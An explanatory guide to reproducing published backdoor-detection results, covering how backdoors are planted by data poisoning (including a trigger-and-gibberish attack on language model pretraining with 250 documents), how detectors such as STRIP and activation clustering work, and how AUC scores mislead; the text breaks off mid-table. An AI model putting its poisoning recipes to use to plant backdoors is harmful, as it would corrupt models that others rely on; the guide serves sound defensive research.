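# Reproducing a published backdoor-detection result and judging a near-perfect AUC

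## Backdoors, detectors and the AUC score

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or a wider context. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, which means adding or altering some samples so that the trigger occurs together with the unwanted behaviour. The model then learns to associate the two.

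Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations of backdoor attacks to 2017. Many of the defences that soon followed are detectors, programs that score how suspicious an input, a training sample or a whole model is. Papers often sum up a detector's performance in one number, the AUC, which is 1 when the scores separate the bad cases from the good ones without error.

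### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The classic image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which backdoored a network that sorts US road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean model, so a customer who checked it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject it. A real yellow note on a stop sign near the researchers' office also triggered the backdoor.

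Language models are open to the same attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, poisoned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study. A model trained on such documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack succeeded at every model size tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100.

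The *poisoning rate* is the fraction of training samples that are poisoned. Guo and colleagues define it this way, and they define a second rate as the same fraction within a single class. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical training set has ten classes with 5,000 benign images each, and an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one class. The poisoned images make up about 1% of the whole set (500 of 50,500) but about 9% of that class (500 of 5,500).

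Papers also calculate the poisoning percentage from different totals. Gu and colleagues express theirs as a share of the original training set and then add the poisoned copies to it, so their 10% is 9.1% by the formula of Guo and colleagues. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe one attack as poisoning 600 of 50,000 digits (1.2%), but in the next sentence they train on those 600 plus 44,000 clean ones (1.3%). For text, the percentage can be of documents or of tokens. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The attack worked on both, which is why they hold that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than the percentage. Anyone who copies only the percentage into a smaller experiment may therefore have too few poisoned samples for a backdoor to form.

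The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour occurs. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses this definition. Guo and colleagues also exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. If that class is "speed limit", for example, a model would label a speed-limit sign as one with or without a backdoor. Without this exclusion, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would show a 10% success rate in a hypothetical test with ten equally sized classes.

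The choice of inputs can matter even more. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work on only seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those seven classes, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks.

Some backdoors have no natural success rate. For the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and their models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents ended above 200. For another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, they counted how often the attack succeeded and how often the model correctly stayed in English when the prompt contained a similar-looking but different trigger. The second count tests whether the model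 responds only to the trigger itself or to anything resembling it.

### What a detector judges

A detector may judge a single input while the model is in use, a sample in the training set, or a whole model. Guo and colleagues classify defences similarly. The three tasks differ in what counts as a positive or a negative and in what the detector can examine.

| Object judged | Positive case | Negative case | What the detector may use |
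|---|---|---|---|
| Input at run time | An input with the trigger, given to a backdoored model | An input without the trigger, given to the same model | The input, the model's outputs or activations, often some clean inputs |
| Training sample | A poisoned sample | A benign sample from the same training set | The whole training set with its labels, and often a model trained on it |
| Whole model | A backdoored model | A clean model | The model and often a few clean inputs, but neither the training data nor the trigger |

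STRIP is one of the best-known run-time detectors for images. It blends the incoming image with, for example, 100 clean images and runs the model on every blend. Blending obscures a clean image, so the predictions become uncertain and varied, but a strong trigger survives and keeps the predictions at the attacker's target class. The score is an entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes, and a low value marks a triggered input. Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes across the blends, but their formula averages the entropy of each blend's class probabilities, so a reimplementation from the description alone could compute a different score.

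*ConfGuard* (2025) proposes a detector for language models that checks for unusually high confidence in the output. This assumes, as *BackFlush* (2026) states, that backdoored models respond to triggers with excessive certainty. Other run-time detectors use the model's internal activations, as do the linear probes for "sleeper agents", which are language models with a deliberately planted backdoor.

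Activation clustering works on the training set. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on the suspect data, record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample, and split the samples of each label into two clusters. A stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign carry the same label, but the network uses different features to classify them, so they tend to fall into different clusters. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, its samples are suspected of being poisoned. The method needs no data known to be clean. Chen and colleagues also tested it on film reviews, after adding a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. Anti-backdoor learning, described by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *BackdoorBench*, instead identifies poisoned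 samples by their lower loss early in training, since models fit them faster than clean ones.

Neural Cleanse checks whole models for backdoors. According to Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, it uses optimisation to try to reconstruct a hidden trigger for each class. Their own method computes a small change that makes the model misclassify one image, then measures how often the same change makes it misclassify other images. The change works on other images more often in backdoored models, which in effect have a universal shortcut built in. Some evaluations test for more than a yes-or-no answer. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and scores a defence on whether it recovers the planted trigger.

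A good result on one of these tasks is no evidence about another. In each test, Gao and colleagues used a fair number of inputs, 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered, but only one backdoored model.

### From scores to the AUC

To turn a score into a verdict, the user sets a threshold and flags every case at or above it. If a low score means suspicious, as with STRIP, the user first reverses its sign. Each threshold gives a *true positive rate*, the share of positives flagged, and a *false positive rate*, the share of negatives flagged. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds.

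STRIP's results for handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger give three points on an ROC curve. With thresholds set for false positive rates of 3%, 2% and 1%, the detector missed 0.75%, 1.1% and 1.85% of the triggered digits, so the true positive rates were 99.25%, 98.9% and 98.15%. Gao and colleagues call a missed trigger a "false acceptance", which a reader used to other conventions could mistake for a false alarm. They also write that a 1% false positive rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, which their figure of 1.85% contradicts.

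The AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5, on average, for random guessing. It has a second, equivalent definition that is easier to work with: the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting half. To compute it, compare every positive with every negative:

AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of positives × number of negatives)

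In a constructed example, four positives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes 16 positive-negative pairs.

- The positive at 0.9 is higher than all four negatives: 4.
- The positive at 0.8 is also higher than all four: 4.
- The positive at 0.6 is higher than 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1: 3.
- The positive at 0.4 ties with one negative and is higher than two: 2.5.

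The sum is 13.5, and 13.5 ÷ 16 is 0.84. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten or moving the top positive from 0.9 to 0.99 would not change the result.

An AUC is computed from pairs of one positive and one negative, so it depends on both classes as well as the detector. Suppose the constructed positives are prompts that contain a rare trigger word. We keep the detector and these positives fixed and change only the negatives, starting with the original mixture, then using short everyday prompts, and then prompts that contain other rare words.

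| Negatives (constructed) | Their scores | Pairs, ties as half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 13.5 of 16 | 0.84 |
| Everyday prompts | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |
| Prompts with other rare words | 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 8.5 of 16 | 0.53 |

The same detector scores as perfect or as barely better than chance, depending on which examples the evaluator chose for the harmless set.

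The choice of backdoored models matters just as much. On one round of TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and backdoored models, the method of Huster and Ekwedike reached an AUC of 0.90 when the triggers were coloured polygons and 0.79 when they were photographic filters. Researchers tend to test defences on easy data. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection. When they retested selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

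Perfect separation does occur in published results. In one CIFAR-10 experiment of Gao and colleagues, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. Every triggered image therefore had lower entropy than every clean one, which gives an AUC of exactly 1 on those images, or exactly 0 if the sign of the entropy score is not reversed. How well such a result would hold for new cases, or at the very low false positive rates that a deployed detector needs, depends on the number of cases tested.

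Even with more test cases, an AUC near 1 would not show why the two sets of scores separate. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of the triggers, after checking that this corner is always dark in the clean images. A program that reads the brightness of that pixel would therefore also reach an AUC of 1 on clean against triggered digits without running the network, and it would score the same if the network had no backdoor. Whoever reproduces such a result, or judges a reproduction, has to find out whether the backdoor in the model produced the separation or whether the two sets of test cases already differed in a way that a simple program could detect.

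## Deciding what a faithful reproduction must match

People use the word "reproduction" for three activities. In a *rerun*, they run the original code on the original data. In a *reimplementation*, they write their own code for the method or rebuild the data to match the original description. In a *test on new data*, they apply the method under conditions the original did not cover, such as another attack or a larger model. A detector with a published AUC of 0.99 can pass one of these and fail another, so readers learn very little from a bare statement that the result "reproduced".

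### What each kind of reproduction can establish

A successful rerun shows that the released files produce the published number, which rules out a copying error or a lost script. It does not show that the code is right, because errors in the original code carry over into any rerun, as Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*.

A rerun that starts from saved models also checks less than one that trains them again. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) lets evaluators of its code package start from saved models, because retraining everything would exceed their one-day limit. They can then recompute the scores and metrics, but they don't learn whether retraining would give similar models. Similarly, a good result from rerunning a backdoor detector on the original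 backdoored model supports a claim about that model, but newly trained models are needed to support a claim about the attack in general.

A reimplementation tests whether the result depends on the original code. If an independent version gives a similar AUC, a bug in the original code is unlikely to explain the result, although both versions can share a mistake in the design of the test. A much lower AUC is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the original code, the new code or an undocumented detail.

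Reimplementation also lets researchers compare several methods under the same conditions. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* rebuilt eight intrusion detectors in one framework. Recent studies in that field had reported near-perfect detection, but the rebuilt systems had nine shortcomings that, according to the paper, made them unfit for practical use.

A test on new data measures how widely a result applies. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three detectors on them, including Neural Cleanse. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks on different types of network but missed successful attacks of another type, Narcissus. Testing only Narcissus would have revealed a limit of these detectors without refuting a claim about BadNets.

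The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, uses its own terms. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines them as follows:

- **Repeatability:** researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- **Reproducibility:** an independent group gets the same result with the authors' own artifacts, meaning their code, data and other digital files.
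- **Replicability:** an independent group gets the same result with artifacts that it developed completely independently.

A rerun by outsiders therefore tests reproducibility, and a full reimplementation tests replicability. Many reimplementations fall between the two because they combine new code with the authors' data. None of the three terms covers a test on new data. Olszewski and colleagues use definitions from the US National Academy of Sciences, which include *generalizability*, the extent to which a finding applies in other environments.

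ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so older papers need extra care. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), badges issued until 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions, and ACM did not change the badged documents. A "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper therefore means that the other team used some of the authors' artifacts.

### Why a matching AUC is neither necessary nor sufficient

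Training is partly random, so even a faithful repetition will rarely give the same AUC to the third decimal place. The first version of the badge rules, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), requires only agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. Differences should not change the paper's main claims. The artifact evaluation guidelines on secartifacts have a similar rule.

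A percentage tolerance can be loose for an AUC near 1. Olszewski and colleagues accepted any result within 5% of the published figure. If the published AUC were 0.99, a reproduction with an AUC of 0.941 would pass, even though it would put about 6% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 1% for the published detector.

An exact match can also be misleading. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined nine released intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in graphs of a computer's processes, files and network connections. One of them, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on a standard dataset and had a reported precision (the share of detections that are correct) of 0.938. Only seven of the 994 alarms were on items labelled as part of the attack in ThreaTrace's own list. The scoring method also counts labelled items up to two connections away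 from an alarm as correct detections, which gives 12,847 correct detections out of 13,690. A rerun would give 0.938 again, but an operator who read this figure as the share of correct alarms would be badly misled.

The released model for another detector, MAGIC, does reproduce the published result. However, MAGIC's paper describes a threshold based on the false positive rate on benign data, while the released code uses the test labels to help pick the threshold. The AUC uses no threshold, but researchers can also use test labels to choose a layer or a saved model. Moon and colleagues measured the effect on 160 trained models in four configurations. When they stopped using test labels to decide which saved version of each model to report, the average score, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, fell by 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the configuration. The order of the four configurations stayed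 the same, so checking only which one came first would not have revealed the problem.

A reimplementation can reach the published AUC by a different route. If the negatives are of several kinds, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each kind, weighted by how many negatives of that kind the test set contains. In this constructed example, both detectors score 0.95:

| | Everyday prompts | Prompts with other rare words | Overall AUC |
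|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% of negatives, AUC 1.00 | 50% of negatives, AUC 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Reimplementation | 90% of negatives, AUC 1.00 | 10% of negatives, AUC 0.50 | 0.95 |

The original detector can usually distinguish the trigger from other rare words. The reimplemented version does no better than chance at this, but its easier test set doesn't reveal the failure.

### How often reproduction works

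Olszewski and colleagues collected 744 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. About 60% came without code. They tried to run the 298 code packages they could obtain, allowing at most an hour of debugging and ten hours of training for each. Of these, 56% did not run, 20% ran and came within 5% of the published result, and 4% gave a different result. Most of the others ran but lacked parameters, files or usable output.

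These figures partly reflect the time limit, since a package that still fails after an hour may work after a day. They also describe older software, and the most common problem was outdated or missing dependencies. When a package produced a comparable result, it matched the published one about five times out of six (20% matched and 4% did not). For these papers, getting the code to run was a much bigger obstacle than getting the right number.

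Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (AAAI-25). They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. Six reproductions succeeded, five partly succeeded, six failed and five gave no result.

| What the original authors shared | Studies | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
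|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Reproductions at least partly succeeded in 86% of cases with code and data, and in 33% with data alone. The gap is large, but one more failure among the seven cases with code and data would have lowered the 86% to 71%. Researchers who share code may also work more carefully, so it is unclear how much the code itself helped.

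Intrusion detection is a closer parallel to backdoor detection, because its researchers also look for rare attacks and report near-perfect scores. Abrar, Shamail and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce eight such systems in *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning*. Although all eight came from leading venues and were at most four years old, the team found incomplete or broken code, missing datasets and preprocessing steps, and unclear or inconsistent descriptions of the experiments.

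The three studies define success differently, so their rates can't be combined into one figure, and none of them covers backdoor detectors. Still, they are good reason to expect gaps in the published description and to look for them before starting.

### What to write down before running any code

The table lists what a reproducer should copy from the original paper and code. The last column describes the problem caused by changing each item, whether on purpose or by accident.

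| Item | What to record | What a change puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The number, the experiment behind it and the conclusion that the authors draw | The reproduction may test a different claim. "Detects BadNets on CIFAR-10" needs less evidence than "detects backdoors" |
| Kind of detector | Whether it judges inputs, training samples or whole models | The two AUCs no longer measure the same task |
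| Access | Outputs, activations, weights, clean data, any knowledge of the trigger | Extra access makes the task easier, and less access makes it harder |
| Positive and negative classes | The source and number of each, and any exclusions | The AUC can rise or fall with no change in the detector |
| Attack and poisoning rate | Trigger, target, number of poisoned samples, and the total behind any percentage | The backdoor may be weaker, or may not form at all |
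| Training recipe | Starting weights, data, learning rate and its schedule, number of steps, seeds | The model may represent the backdoor differently or never learn it |
| Preprocessing | Every step in order, such as cropping, scaling, splitting text into tokens or adding a prompt template | A step can remove the trigger, or add a difference between the classes |
| Layer and hyperparameters | The values, and the data on which the authors chose them | A new search on the test data can inflate the AUC |
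| Split | Which cases served for fitting, for choosing settings and for testing | Near-copies of test cases may end up in the fitting data |
| Metric and its direction | The formula, the positive class, and whether a high score is suspicious | A reversed sign turns an AUC of 0.99 into 0.01 |
| Seeds | The seed for each random step, the number of runs, and whether the authors report the mean or the best | Nobody can tell normal variation from a failed reproduction |

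Some of these items cause trouble in combination. Suppose the original authors pasted a small trigger into the corner of each poisoned image after random cropping, and a reimplementer pastes it before. Cropping will then cut the trigger off some images, so the new model trains on fewer working triggers than the original did, even though the poisoning rate is the same.

A reproduction must also match how the metric is calculated. When a paper covers 20 backdoored models, one researcher might compute an AUC for each model and average them, while another might pool all the scores and compute a single AUC. If one model's scores are generally higher than another's, the two methods can give quite different results.

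Gundersen and colleagues recorded which problems accompanied failed reproductions. In five studies, the dataset they found online did not match the one in the paper, and in four, the paper did not describe how the data was split. They could not reproduce any of these studies, even partly. They at least partly reproduced all four studies with unspecified random seeds.

This is too little evidence to conclude that seeds do not matter. The researchers list missing seeds as a problem with the code, which they could inspect only where the authors had shared it, and nearly all of those studies reproduced anyway. The sample is also very small. Still, the finding suggests settling the data and the split first.

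When the paper omits an item, the entry should read "not stated", followed by the value used and its source. The best source is the released code, then any earlier work whose set-up the authors adopted, then the authors. Gundersen and colleagues cite earlier work by Raff in which the share of reproducible papers rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors.

If nobody can supply the value, the reproducer has to guess, and should try more than one value where this takes little time or compute. For example, an entry might read: "Neither the paper nor the code states the layer. We tried layers 8, 16 and 24, which we chose before testing, and we report all three AUCs." Reporting only the best of the three would bias the result in the detector's favor.

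When the paper and the code disagree, as with the threshold in MAGIC, the entry should contain both versions. The code shows how the authors probably obtained their number, and the paper shows what they claim to have tested. Running both is worthwhile if the difference could affect the AUC.

### The authors' code or a benchmark's

Many well-known attacks and defences have two sources of code, the authors' own release and a benchmark that reimplements many methods in one framework. BackdoorBench, for example, includes sixteen attacks. A benchmark can save weeks of work and runs competing methods on the same data. In *PIDSMAKER*, Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) built a similar framework for intrusion detectors because earlier studies had used different preprocessing, splits, labels and metrics.

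Using a benchmark adds a second layer of decisions, which neither the original authors nor the person running the benchmark made. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found a clear case in BackdoorBench. The original code for the WaNet attack trains for many hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) and lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. BackdoorBench keeps this schedule but stops after 100 epochs, so the learning rate never falls and the model remains under-trained. BackdoorBench's versions of two other attacks, BPP and Input-Aware, have the same fault.

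Xu and colleagues then changed only the schedule. The WaNet models' average accuracy on clean images rose from 90.05% to 92.69%, and the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in all eleven training runs, up from eight of eleven.

They were studying how much accuracy a model loses when a defence removes its backdoor, and did not test detectors. Still, if a researcher had used the original settings to produce eleven "backdoored" models, three would have had a weak backdoor or none. A detector that did not flag those three would have scored lower because of the benchmark's error.

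The 2022 BackdoorBench paper listed the schedule, so any reader could have noticed it. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark. Thirteen reused its models, and none of the 48 mentioned the under-training.

Even a simple method can behave differently in two code bases. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data, using BackdoorBench's settings. This removed the BadNets backdoor from all eleven models in BackdoorBench, but from only one of eight in their own code. The two set-ups also differed in network and poisoning rate, neither of which the label "fine-tuning against BadNets" specifies.

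A benchmark can also copy a flaw from the original. Moon and colleagues found that a programming error in the intrusion detector Velox gave it information it was not supposed to have about each item's number of connections. The PIDSMAKER framework had the same error. It also selects saved models by their test results, which affects every detector it includes. Agreement between a benchmark and an original release is therefore weak evidence if one took its code from the other.

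To judge a published AUC, a reproducer should start with the authors' code, since it is the best record of what they did. A benchmark is more useful as a second implementation, or when a method's original code no longer runs. If the two give different results, comparing their configuration files line by line is a good start, because the fault in BackdoorBench was in three settings in such a file. The reproducer should record the exact version of any code used.

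BackdoorBench also does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, which is a restriction for anyone who needs clean models for comparison. Xu and colleagues instead poisoned ten or fewer of the 50,000 images and kept only models with an attack success rate below 5%.

### Fixing the criteria for success beforehand

A reproducer who has filled in the list still has many choices to make, and each affects the AUC. If the paper reports 0.99 and the reproducer gets 0.93, they can call it close enough or keep changing the layer until the AUC rises. A reproducer who doubts the paper can stop at the first low result. Criteria written and dated before the first run prevent reproducers from deciding what counts as a match, or when to stop, based on the results they get.

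Gundersen and colleagues provide a useful model for grading reproductions. They call an experiment identical if its output equals the original, consistent if the output differs but leads to the same conclusion, and failed otherwise. A study is a success if all completed experiments are identical or consistent, a partial success if only some are, and a failure if none are. If the researchers could not complete any experiment, the grade is "no result".

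However, the grades should appear beside counts of the experiments behind them. One paper in their sample contained 68 experiments. The researchers completed eight, of which one agreed with the original and seven failed, and they graded the paper a partial success. They graded another paper a full success based on one completed experiment out of ten.

Xu and colleagues kept to such criteria even when this meant reporting failures. They wrote down their predictions before the new runs. At a poisoning rate of 1%, for example, most of the backdoors did not form, and they counted all four of their predictions for that rate as failed. They also disclosed six analysis decisions they made after seeing data. They kept the dated files themselves instead of using a public registry, so readers have to take the dates on trust.

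The criteria below are an invented example for a paper that reports an AUC of 0.99 on one backdoored model. The reproducer will train five new models with the same recipe.

- **Valid test:** the attack success rate is at least 90% on all five models.
- **Success:** the AUC is at least 0.97 on all five.
- **Partial success:** the AUC is at least 0.97 on one to four of them.
- **Failure:** the AUC is below 0.97 on every model.
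- **No result:** the code does not run, or the test is not valid.

The limit of 0.97 should come from the original claim. If the authors recommend the detector for daily use, the reproducer can work out how low the AUC could fall before that advice stopped making sense. The condition on attack success keeps the test fair to the detector, since even a perfect detector cannot find a backdoor that never formed.

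## Rebuilding the benign and poisoned data

About 80% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed come with code. The code may not be enough to reproduce an AUC, because the score also depends on the exact test images or prompts, which may be behind dead links or in a private folder. Anyone who has to rebuild them should aim for a test set in which the trigger is the only systematic difference between positives and negatives.

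The steps below are for a detector that checks inputs at run time. Some steps change for a detector that searches a training set, as noted in each case. A detector that checks whole models needs a pool of trained models instead.

### Choosing and splitting the base items

The benign and poisoned examples should come from the same collection of base items, which are the ordinary prompts or images to which the reproducer may add the trigger. If the triggered prompts began as customer-service questions and the benign ones are encyclopaedia sentences, a detector can reach a high AUC by recognising the topic.

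A dataset treated as benign can still contain images that a backdoor detector scores as suspicious. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They ran a detector on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, without poisoning it, and looked at the images with the most suspicious scores. Some were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available". Others showed a birthday cake with number-shaped candles and appeared 798 times, always with the same caption.

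The cake works as an accidental backdoor. When the researchers reconstructed a trigger from a model trained on CC3M and pasted it onto other photographs, the attack succeeded on 92.38% of them. The same procedure gave 98.92% on a publicly released model. Their smallest deliberate attack poisoned 0.01% of the data, or about 230 of their 2.3 million pairs, and the "benign" data contained more than three times that many cakes. A detector that flags the cakes is arguably right, but each flagged cake lowers the AUC because it is labeled benign.

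The highest-scoring negatives are worth inspecting by hand. Deleting them one by one would inflate the AUC, because it would remove only negatives that lower it. A safer method is to write a content-based rule, such as "remove all placeholder images", apply it to every base item, and report the AUC before and after.

The cake items are also near-duplicates, which make the test unreliable if some copies are used to fit the detector and others to test it. The reproducer should group near-duplicates and keep one item from each group, or at least keep each group on one side of the split. This has to happen before adding triggers, because a similarity filter run afterwards may group the triggered items by their shared trigger and remove many of the positives.

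If the original poisoned training set contained duplicates, the reproducer should keep them. Some detectors score each sample by its distance from its neighbours, and removing duplicates would change those distances.

The next step is to split the base items into one set for fitting the detector and choosing its settings, and another for testing. Neither set should overlap with the backdoored model's training data, because the model may respond differently to images it has already seen. The split should come before the triggers are added, though it is often tempting to do it afterwards, when the finished cases are all in one file.

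Suppose a reproducer has 100 base prompts, adds the trigger to 50, and writes every prompt in ten templates, which gives 1,000 cases. The reproducer then fits a linear probe on 800 cases drawn at random and tests it on the other 200. Almost every test case has other versions of the same prompt in the fitting data, all with the same label. A program that memorised which prompts had the trigger would reach an AUC of 1 without checking for the trigger.

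The error can also lower the score. If each prompt appears once with the trigger and once without, a probe that memorised one version will tend to mislabel the other. Splitting the base prompts before creating their variants prevents both problems.

When a detector searches a training set, it judges the training data itself, so there is no held-out set of this kind. The reproducer can still choose the detector's settings on a separately poisoned dataset.

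### Adding the trigger to copies

For each base item in the test set, the reproducer makes two copies and adds the trigger to one. The two classes then have the same subjects, lengths and image quality, except where the trigger changes them. For example, an inserted word makes a prompt slightly longer, so the reproducer also needs matched controls.

Published tests often use separate items for the two classes. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a standard set of 12,630 traffic-sign photographs, adding the trigger to 632 and leaving 11,998 clean. The classes share a source, but no triggered photograph has a clean copy in the test. If the 632 were chosen at random, chance differences between the classes are probably small. An unlucky draw matters more in the paper's test on image captions, which has only 100 triggered images.

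Pairs also allow a second measurement, the share of pairs in which the triggered copy scores higher than its own twin. In this constructed example, the trigger always adds 0.1 to the score:

| Base item | Benign copy | Triggered copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The triggered copy scores higher than its benign twin in all four pairs. The AUC, which compares every triggered copy with every benign one, is only 10 ÷ 16, or 0.63, because scores vary more between items than between twins. The detector responds to the trigger, but it would be of little use to someone who sees one input at a time. The AUC is still the figure to compare with the paper's, and the paired result helps explain a low AUC.

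The trigger must match the original in detail, and the name of the attack doesn't fully describe it. For 32 × 32 images, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, used a coloured BadNets patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which covers 2.4% of the image. Huang, Li and colleagues used a white 10 × 10 patch for two of their attacks, which covers 9.8%. A detector that hides parts of the image could easily perform better on one patch than the other.

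Pal and colleagues list the settings for all their attacks, and some would be hard to guess. In their Blend attack, each new pixel is 80% of the original plus 20% of a random pattern. For Adaptive-Blend, they cut the trigger into 16 pieces and used half of them in training images but all of them in test images. Anyone who applied the training recipe to the test images would get a weaker trigger. Adaptive-Blend also leaves the correct label on half of the training images that contain the trigger, so anyone testing a detector on the training set has to decide whether those images count as poisoned.

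Poisoned training samples can differ from benign ones in their captions as well as the trigger. In most of their attacks on CLIP, Huang, Erfani and colleagues replaced the captions of poisoned images with standard phrases such as "a photo of a banana". An older detector, Cognitive Distillation, had an AUC of 0.97 on one such attack. In another version, the researchers added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target, and left the captions unchanged. The AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance. The researchers suggest the captions as an explanation, but the poisoning rate also differed (0.01% against 0.07%), so the captions may not be the whole reason. Someone who writes new captions when rebuilding the data could change the AUC even if the images stay the same.

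It also matters whether the poisoned samples replace their originals or are added alongside them. Pal and colleagues replaced the originals, whereas Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the full training set. With added copies, the model trains on the same picture with two different labels, which may affect the training loss that some detectors use as a score.

### Processing both copies in the same way

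After adding the trigger, the reproducer should send both the benign and triggered copies through the same code for resizing, compression, prompt templates and tokenisation. Separate scripts for the two classes are risky. If one script loads benign images directly and another saves triggered images as JPEGs before loading them, only the triggered images will contain traces of an extra round of compression.

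Compression can also disable a trigger. When Huang, Li and colleagues compressed images to a JPEG quality of 20 out of 100, their detector missed slightly more images from one attack. The attack did not succeed more often, however, and they concluded that the trigger no longer worked on some images. For an attack on larger images, the detector failed completely once the quality fell below 40. Saving images at a different quality when reproducing a result may therefore change how well the attack works, how well the detector works, or both.

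The trigger's final size depends on whether it is pasted before or after the image is resized. The same paper describes a 32 × 32 trigger for images of 224 × 224 pixels, but gives the size of the ImageNet test images as 224 × 224 in one place and 256 × 256 in another. Pasting the trigger onto a 256 × 256 image and then shrinking the image to 224 × 224 reduces the trigger to 28 × 28.

In text, a length limit can remove the trigger altogether. Suppose the trigger goes at the end of each prompt and the code keeps only the first 128 tokens. Every prompt that already has 128 tokens or more will lose its trigger. Its benign and poisoned copies will then be identical but have opposite labels, so even the best possible detector can only give them the same score.

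The position of the trigger matters for a probe that reads the activations at the last token. If the trigger comes at the end of the input, the last token differs between the classes, and the probe can succeed by recognising that token. A prompt template that adds the same closing text after every prompt makes the last token the same in both classes, so leaving out the template could make a hard test trivial.

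Two checks catch most of these errors. The first is to run the code with an empty trigger, which should give two identical copies of every item. The second is to run it with the real trigger and check that the copies differ only where the trigger is. For text, the reproducer can compare the tokens that reach the model, because an inserted word can change how its neighbours split into tokens. For images, the reproducer can subtract one copy from the other, allowing for some spread around the trigger after JPEG compression.

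### Checking that the backdoor works

Before running any detector, the reproducer should measure the attack success rate on the triggered test items and the model's accuracy on the benign ones. Both measurements should use the fully processed items, since those are the detector's inputs.

WaNet, which BackdoorBench under-trained, is not the only well-known attack that can fail to produce a working backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran several attacks on three datasets and four types of network. The table gives their average attack success rates without any defence, from the lowest to the highest of the four networks:

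| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
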